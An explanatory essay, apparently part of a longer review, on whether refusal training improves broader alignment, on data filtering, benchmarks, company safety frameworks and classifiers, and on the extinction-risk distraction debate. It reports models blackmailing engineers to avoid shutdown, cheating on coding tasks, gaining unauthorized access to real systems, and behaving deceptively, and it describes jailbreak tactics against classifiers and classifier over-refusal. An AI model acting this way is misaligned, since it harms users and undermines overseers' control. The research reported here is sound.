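Refusal training might teach a model to begin a refusal without giving it a broader disposition to avoid harm. In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that the safety training of the time was "shallow" because it mostly affected the first few words of a model's reply.

Safety training does sometimes survive later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents, models that take actions with tools instead of only replying, on legitimate requests that were risky to carry out. When the researchers trained the agents first for safety and then for helpfulness, 84% of the safety gains remained. However, those agents were learning to avoid accidents, not to refuse requests from criminals.

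Refusals do not transfer reliably to requests for the same harm in another format. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) and *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) both report that models which decline a harmful request in conversation will often carry it out when working as agents. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) suggests that this happens because the harm in a conversation is in the text, which the model can inspect and decline to write. The harm in an action often depends on whether the person had the authority to ask for it, and the model cannot tell that from the request. For example, a hospital's security tester and a thief may want the same command run. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about phishing emails.

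In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models from across the industry, including Claude, sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all the data used to train the Claude 4 models to avoid harm consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the model had learned the good behaviour as part of the Claude character.

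### Training on cases and training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways to fix the problem. They tested each on three "honeypots", scenarios in which an AI can advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. One approach was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. Another used the same kind of scenario, but with answers that discussed the ethics of the situation. In a third data set, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice.

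| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens (word pieces) | Misaligned behaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, AI behaves well and discusses the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

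The advice data did as well as the largest set of honeypots, although it contained about a twenty-eighth as much text and its conversations looked much less like the test. This result depended on the quality of the answers. Before training, Anthropic had Claude rewrite each answer to follow the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

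A low score on the honeypots could mean only that the model had learned to recognize honeypots, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit of many other situations. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour. Training on the honeypots themselves did not reduce misalignment in such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

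Another experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* comes closest to testing whether training a model to refuse harmful requests also improves its other behaviour. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which users made harmful requests or attempted jailbreaks. In some runs they left the requests unchanged but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools, which were never useful. Behaviour in the honeypots improved faster in these runs, even though the honeypots tested for blackmail and sabotage rather than refusal of users' requests. The paper's introduction says this training reduced misalignment "substantially", but the results section describes a "small but significant" improvement, which is the safer reading. The experiment compared two kinds of refusal training, so it cannot show how the model would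 have changed without any.

OpenAI found that good behavior can spread from one subject to another. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. A comparison model got the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on these conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

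Jagadeesh and colleagues repeated the experiment using conversations only about health and tested the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 tests. On impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad health advice made a model behave badly in general. But they designed their data so that a blanket refusal would not be a good answer. They showed that alignment training in one subject can improve alignment in others, but did not show that content moderation improves alignment.

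In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) got less encouraging results from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They taught it a constitution with five rules, including rules against causing harm, lying and gaming evaluations. The model then gave fewer harmful answers and cheated less on simple writing tasks. It did not cheat less on realistic programming tasks, and it ended up lying about as often as it had at the start. In an agent test like Anthropic's, it took harmful actions about as often as before or somewhat more often, depending on the version of the constitution.

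One version gave no reasons for the rules, one cited the constitution's own authority, and one appealed to American interests. The resulting models differed little. The apparent contradiction with Kutasov and colleagues may be explained by the fact that the experiments tested different things. Anthropic's best data showed Claude working through particular dilemmas, while Khursheed and colleagues compared general justifications, one of which was unusual. They also tested only one small model and trained it once on each version.

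Later training can also undo some of the benefit. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for cheating at programming, the ones with a constitution learned to cheat too. Adding questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, did not help. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

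In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported another partly negative result. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that made good choices, a second on the same number about AIs that made bad choices, and a third on none. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the models ranked in the expected order. In conversation, both models trained on documents behaved as well as or better than the third, perhaps because any discussion of alignment draws a model's attention to it. On tests of agents, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

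The outcome may depend on how a model interprets its training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. The same set of refusals might similarly teach one model to protect people and another to avoid certain words. If so, developers could increase how much refusal training improves broader alignment by changing how they teach refusals.

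### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Filtering the training data is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of teaching the model to withhold it. Researchers can test it by comparing models trained with and without the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) studied filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models and concluded that it makes them harder to tamper with. This is probably because a model that has only learned to refuse still has the knowledge, and somebody who downloads it can train the refusals away. If the model never read the material, they have to supply it themselves.

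Filtering training data can make a new model less capable of harm than it would otherwise have been, but still more dangerous than the previous model. In a hypothetical hacking test, a company's previous model scores 40%, and its new model would score 80% without filtering. Removing material about cyberattacks from the training data lowers the new model's score to 70%. The score still rises by 30 points instead of 40, so the filter cancels only a quarter of the increase.

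This method is probably hard to apply to hacking. Someone who understands how programs work and can spot mistakes in them already has much of what an attacker needs, and no company would remove ordinary programming skills from a model it wanted to sell. Instructions for making a particular pathogen are easier to separate from the rest of biology, though a sufficiently capable model might still work out some of what was removed.

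Even a perfect filter of this kind would not make a model less likely to be misaligned, because it would leave the model's aims unchanged. Suppose a model cheats on its tasks whenever it detects no monitoring. Removing everything about viruses from its training data would reduce its knowledge of viruses but would not stop the cheating. The filter would still limit some of the damage if the model tried to make a biological weapon, because the model would lack the necessary knowledge, as would a terrorist relying on it.

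If models learn villainous characters from their training data, developers might be able to improve a model's aims by filtering out stories about villains. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of the features behind emergent misalignment and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, although fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same stories did. Removing the stories might therefore have little effect, but Vetter and colleagues did not test this. Kutasov and colleagues tried adding good examples instead. Training on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs reduced Claude's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

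### What safety benchmarks measure

All of these experiments rely on benchmarks, standard sets of tests that produce a score. If a benchmark mainly measures how capable a model is, a developer can get a higher "safety" score by building a bigger model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often safety benchmarks mainly measure capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

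The researchers first collected the results of 26 chatbot models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put all the tests on the same scale. They then gave each model a single capability score using the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of test results that spreads the models out as much as possible. If strong models tend to do well on every test and weak models badly, this score amounts to a measure of general ability. Here it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

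They then calculated a rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, which shows how similarly the two order the models. Suppose five models have these ranks:

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n models, the rank correlation is

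ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are exactly opposite. A correlation of 0.8 means that a more capable model will usually get a better safety score. With only five models, it could be due to chance, because 8 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation at least that high. Ren and colleagues had more models, so their high correlations are much less likely to be due to chance.

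They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. In their results, a higher score on a safety benchmark always means a safer model:

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Whether people prefer the model's answers | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Difficult questions used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.78 to 0.89 |
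| Avoiding social bias (three main tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks closely followed capability. Larger models did not automatically do better on tests of bias and jailbreaks, but they mostly did on the tests that companies labelled "alignment". This fits poorly with the view that alignment is the serious part of AI safety and content moderation is public relations. However, those alignment tests measured whether people liked a model's answers. Flattery and harmful conduct in games are closer to misalignment, and more capable models did worse on both.

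A low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. The weapons result is unsurprising, because models with more knowledge get worse safety scores on that benchmark. The models also ranged from very small to fairly large by the standards of early 2024, and capability would probably explain less of the difference in safety scores among models of similar ability.

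Transfer depends more on how safety benchmarks relate to one another than on how they relate to capability, which Ren and colleagues studied. If one underlying quality made models safe, a model that did well on one test should do well on most of them. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this for OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, using tests of cheating, scheming, flattery, accuracy and other behaviour. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is very weak but more than chance would produce. The first principal component accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 71% for Ren and colleagues' capability tests, although the two studies used different models.

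Some tests were much more closely related. For instance, Jagadeesh and colleagues' own measure of beneficial traits had a correlation of 0.84 with a test of deception. Domingues and colleagues found a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement when they put Betley and colleagues' original questions to their 104 fine-tuned models. The share of malicious answers was a good guide to how much a model's behaviour had changed overall, but it explained only 28% of the variation in deception. Two models with the same share of malicious answers usually still differed substantially on at least one of the eight behaviours, and the largest difference was most often in deception.

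## How AI companies divide and weigh the work

Besides their usage policies, AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. A company can use its framework to justify holding a model back. It can ban a customer over a harm that appears only in its usage policy, but it has not promised to delay a model because of that harm.

### Which harms can hold up a release

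Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Version 3.4 of the scaling policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version in December.

The table compares it with Anthropic's usage policy and the equivalent documents from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's policy both took effect in November. The other documents are older: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024.

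| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Both | Both | Framework; policy only in general terms |
| Cyberattacks | Usage policy | Both | Both |
| Large-scale manipulation or deception | Usage policy | Usage policy | Both |
| AI that automates AI research | Framework | Framework | Framework |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Framework | Framework, with no threshold of its own | Framework |
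| Child sexual abuse material | Usage policy | Usage policy | Usage policy |
| Hatred or hate-based violence | Usage policy | Usage policy | Usage policy |
| Erotica for adults | Usage policy | Neither | Usage policy |

The three companies' written frameworks allow concerns about catastrophic misuse and misalignment, but not content moderation, to hold up a release. The companies call all of this work safety, but their frameworks apply something close to the narrow sense of the term.

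Christiano predicted that developers would make different choices about content, and the row on erotica shows that they have. Anthropic forbids customers to generate sex scenes or engage in erotic chat. OpenAI's list forbids sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualizes minors, but doesn't mention erotica for adults.

Some rules in usage policies concern neither content nor misuse. Both Anthropic and OpenAI require human review when customers use AI for certain decisions about people's health, credit or legal rights, where the main danger is that the model makes a mistake. Anthropic also forbids sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Both companies forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a rival one. OpenAI argues that this rule helps safety, because the new model could gain the old one's abilities without its safeguards. The rule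 also protects OpenAI's business.

The frameworks are less strict than they may appear in the table. The research organization GovAI writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

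Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all the competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if using AI to do AI research has probably doubled the rate of progress. At double the rate, a year that would normally multiply effective computing power by 9 would multiply it by 81.

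A model that could help an amateur make a known biological weapon falls well short of that threshold. Anthropic plans to keep strong safeguards on such models, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release one. If they justify a release largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the framework doesn't cover.

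OpenAI's 2025 framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model that reaches a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement. Google DeepMind similarly requires a review of the safety case for models that reach its critical levels. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a new requirement to review a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

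Companies can also hold back a model for reasons that their frameworks don't list. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, citing a large increase in the model's hacking ability, although its framework has no threshold for cyberattacks. The table is therefore a more reliable guide to the companies' promises than to their future actions.

### Who does the work

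Anthropic divides its staff differently from how it divides its rules. Its Safeguards team handles everything in the usage policy, from erotic chat to bioweapons. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, a separate team studies the risks of AI models, trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and develops Claude's intended character. A third group tests what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and national security, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

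Anthropic therefore groups catastrophic misuse with misalignment in its framework but with content moderation in its organization. Both groupings suit their purposes. The framework sorts harms by how bad they could be, which matters when deciding whether to release a model. The organization groups teams by method, and content moderation and bioweapons prevention use largely the same methods.

A series of accidents in 2026 showed what each kind of work is for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards against cyber misuse because refusals would have prevented the tests from measuring those skills. A contractor's test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was not. Claude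 Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorized actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had intentionally given it internet access.

Anthropic blamed the intrusions on a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. No user had asked for the intrusions, so this was not misuse. But classifiers that block hacking might have stopped some of them, because a classifier can detect an attack whether or not a user asked for it. Misuse safeguards can therefore limit the damage from misalignment without making a model better aligned.

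Anthropic expects to merge some of these processes. Its framework includes a plan to log all critical AI development inside the company and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, meaning both employees and AI systems. This is close to what Ngo had in mind when he compared monitoring users with monitoring models. The framework also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers adopt an internal usage policy that even the chief executive cannot bypass. That would address the worry that safeguards restrict a company's customers but not its leaders.

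In early 2024, Google moved most of an ethics team into content moderation. It folded 90% of its Responsible Innovation Team, which had reviewed projects against the company's AI principles, into Trust and Safety, a spokesman told Wired in a report that Albergotti cites. Within weeks, Google DeepMind announced a new organization for AI safety and alignment, which included a team working on artificial general intelligence. Google thus placed ethics reviewers with the people who write rules for users, and alignment researchers with the people who build models. The move is weak evidence of how much Google valued either group, because a reviewer may have more influence in a large department that can block a product than in a small team that can only advise.

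Separate departments can cause problems even when the division is reasonable. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco. The paper found that trust and safety staff and "responsible AI" staff use different terms and different lists of harms, and that organizational barriers make it harder for them to share tools. This particularly hurts people who build on open models. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually include content filters, whereas a developer who downloads an open model has to find filters and make them work together.

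### How classifiers work and what they cost

A classifier that blocks help with weapons needs examples to learn from, and there are few real conversations in which somebody tries to build one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) by having a language model invent the examples:

1. The researchers write a "constitution", which in this case is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Recipes for mustard are permitted, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not.
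2. A language model writes a large number of requests and answers of each kind.
3. The researchers translate and reword these examples, and disguise some of them as known types of jailbreak.
4. They train one classifier to judge what users write and another to judge what the model writes. The second updates its score with every new word piece, so it can cut off an answer partway through.

They then tried 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, of which 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

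People did better than the artificial attacks when Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025. Four participants got through all eight levels, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any forbidden question.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Attackers had learned to spread a forbidden request over harmless-looking fragments, or to have the model answer in code words, so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. The new classifier evaluates the request and answer together. Doing this for every conversation would take a lot of computation, so a much lighter test screens everything first and passes on only what looks suspicious. According to Anthropic (2026), the company had planned a similar system for its slower checks as early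 as October 2024, with a small model scanning conversations and a larger one examining those it flagged.

The low-compute test is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it works. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability research, which many alignment researchers pursue in the hope of detecting deception. Most arguments about transfer concern whether misuse work helps alignment, but here a method associated with alignment helped prevent misuse. The new system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to read every exchange in full, and adds about 1% to the total compute. It refuses about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

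Even such small error rates affect many people. Suppose a million harmless requests arrive along with 10 dangerous ones. If a classifier wrongly blocks a share f of the harmless requests and catches a share c of the dangerous ones, the share of its blocks that are justified is

10c / (10c + 1,000,000f)

The table assumes that both systems catch 95.6% of dangerous requests.

| | First version | Successor |
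|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 3,800 | 500 |
| Dangerous requests blocked | about 10 | about 10 |
| Share of blocks that are justified | 0.25% | 1.9% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |

The 3,800 figure is uncertain because it comes from a sample of only 5,000 conversations. The classifiers caused about 19 extra refusals in that sample, too few to rule out chance. But the general result holds for any rare danger. At least 98% of the people either system blocks in this example have done nothing wrong, so banning everyone who triggered a block would be absurd.

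The mistakes also affect some users more than others. Someone who uses Claude to plan dinners will probably never run into one of the 500 wrongful blocks, while a virologist might run into several in a week. Anthropic lets life scientists and security testers apply for adjusted safeguards.

Preventing an epidemic would easily justify 500 wrongful refusals, but preventing a few crude jokes probably would not.

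Classifiers for weapons also get much more testing than a filter for crude jokes would justify. Anthropic has paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and it aimed to build an internal method that would find them at least as well as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, with an automated system. It compared the system with bounty programmes that ran from April to September on its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic graded the result itself, but the bounties at least gave it a concrete standard to meet.

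### Sending a request to a weaker model

A company can send a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that did this for some requests when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 was in the same class as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public two months earlier. The safeguards allowed ordinary customers to use a model of that class, so they affected what Anthropic could sell as well as what its customers could do.

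Wrongly flagging a request does less harm when the company passes it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Suppose the safeguards wrongly flag 1% of a million harmless requests. Refusing them would leave 10,000 requests unanswered, whereas the weaker model would give somewhat worse answers, which many customers may not mind. The company can therefore flag more requests and miss fewer dangerous ones. A criminal whose request is flagged gets only as much help as the weaker model can give, so the arrangement works best when that model is not very dangerous itself.

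The main technical problem is still to sort requests by what they might lead to, as with a filter that blocks erotica, and only the stakes and the response differ. This arrangement, like filtering training data, does not change the stronger model's own aims.

### A content failure and an alignment failure

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it drew America's founders and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong* (2024). Its developers had tuned the system to show a range of people because users all over the world might ask for a picture of, say, a football player. They had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The system had also become more cautious than they intended and refused some harmless requests. Google began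 restoring the feature about six months later.

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

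Both were failures of alignment in the sense that neither system did what its designers intended. But Gemini followed a badly designed instruction too faithfully, and anyone who looked at the pictures could see the mistake. Deception is harder to find because a deceptive model's answers may look fine. OpenAI needed tests designed to expose deception, and it could not be sure that the model behaved the same way when it recognized a test.

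The two cases are also evidence about what companies will give up. Google withdrew a feature over its content because the public reaction was immediate, although no framework required it to. OpenAI postponed a flagship product over a problem that most customers had never seen. OpenAI's delay counts against the suspicion that companies act on safety only when they are embarrassed, but not decisively, because OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. A model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, especially for businesses that let it work on their own systems.

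Microsoft has tried to turn the same concern into a general rule. In September 2026 it published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task that it can complete only by working around the rules. For example, an agent that needs a file it doesn't have permission to open should stop and report the problem, even if it knows how to bypass the restriction.

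Microsoft's code sets rules for the model, while a usage policy sets rules for its users. The code would have forbidden the behaviour behind Anthropic's incidents, in which models did harm to finish a narrow task. But it was still a draft, and Microsoft had not used it in training. The company expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues and by Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the code's effect will depend heavily on how Microsoft teaches it to the model.

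### What companies keep to themselves

Published rules and public failures show little about how much effort a company puts into each kind of work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment, and one of its main claims is that expected harm from known misalignment is low. But writing a long analysis may cost less than running classifiers on every conversation for a week.

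Anthropic also removes some material from the public version of these reports to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety. Under its framework, at least 200 employees see the full text. The framework requires an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions hide something important, or if the oversight trust asks for one. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Neither review has to cover how the company divides its staff or computing power between safeguards and alignment.

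Outsiders cannot freely test the safeguards either. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and bypassing its safeguards, although it allows researchers to evaluate its models within those limits. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its permission. These rules make it easier to ban criminals who claim to be researchers, but as a result, much of the evidence on how well safeguards work comes from the companies or from people they have approved.

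In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It made an unusually specific promise to give the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team broke up in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI has never published figures showing how much of the 20% the team received.

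## Surveys and experiments on whether the two concerns compete for attention

Leike complained that OpenAI gave too little computing power to alignment, but many critics of AI safety think the field's central worry gets too much attention and money. According to their distraction argument, talk of human extinction draws both away from people whom AI is harming now.

### The complaint and its mirror image

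Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected press versions of the argument that warnings about existential risk distract from AI's present harms. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru called warnings of extinction a diversion by people who were also investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy. An editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday stories encourage nations to race to build AI and let a few executives dominate discussion of its regulation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a similar critique by Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, who asked people to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity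 hype".

People who worry about extinction make the opposite complaint. *Big bang, low bar* objects that critics such as *Nature*'s editors want to set existential risk aside, or treat it as a problem for the distant future, in favour of immediate risks. Yudkowsky suspected bias researchers of something similar. *Brainrot* (2026), a review of what chatbot developers have treated as safety, partly supports this complaint because it found that discrimination and hate speech have always been a primary safety concern. But that doesn't show that alignment lost anything, since the companies might not otherwise have spent the money on alignment.

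Both complaints combine claims that need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Distraction argument | Mirror-image complaint | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About concern | Reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms | Reading about present harms makes people worry less about extinction | Experiments on opinion |
| About resources | Institutions that take up extinction do less about present harms | Institutions that take up present harms do less about extinction | Records of laws, grants and jobs |
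| About value | The lost work on present harms would have done more good | The lost work on extinction would have done more good | Estimates of both risks |

The claim about value is the hardest to settle because people disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls that outcome "very unlikely and speculative", so for her almost any attention to it is too much. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could accept that discussing it draws attention away from present harms and still think the discussion worthwhile.

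### What happened when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about concern in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in a similar tone.

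Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
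| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards.

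If the existential headlines distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, though only one of the increases is clearly more than chance. The other rating, in Study 2, fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly misses statistical significance. Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce this drop. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 in Study 3 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true effect there probably lies between −0.2 and +0.4. A drop as large as Study 2's is therefore unlikely, but a very small one is still possible.

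Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. One group read only about immediate harms, so the same design could test the opposite complaint, that attention to immediate harms distracts from existential risks, but the article's regressions cover only the existential headlines.

In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concludes that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says that the distraction claim is simply untrue. It adds that Hoes, who called the existential scenarios "sci-fi doom", was hardly biased in their favour. But the experiments cannot support such a general conclusion, because reading five headlines once is very different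 from following the news for a year, and a rating scale lets people rate every danger highly.

### Why public concern does not settle what institutions do

A voter can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but a legislative committee has limited time to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction when it reviews the evidence. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, regulation and the choice of issues. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. For instance, a committee that asks only which models could cause a catastrophe may never hear about a biased welfare system, even if the public cares a lot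 about bias.

Institutions can also change their priorities without a shift in public opinion. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Their funding produced trained people who took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. If these people displaced anyone who worked on present harms, a survey of the public would not detect it.

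Even with good records, growth in one area can look like a loss in another. Suppose donors give $10 million a year for work on present harms, and new donors then add $30 million for catastrophic risks. The share going to present harms falls from 100% to 25%, but that work still receives $10 million. If instead no new donors arrive and an existing one moves $3 million to catastrophic risks, the share falls only to 70%, but work on present harms loses $3 million.

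Swoboda and colleagues examined how institutions behave by breaking the distraction argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy discussions, companies that steer debate towards future risks, and politicians who legislate for those risks. They asked whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from present harms. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing down the dangers of their products. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

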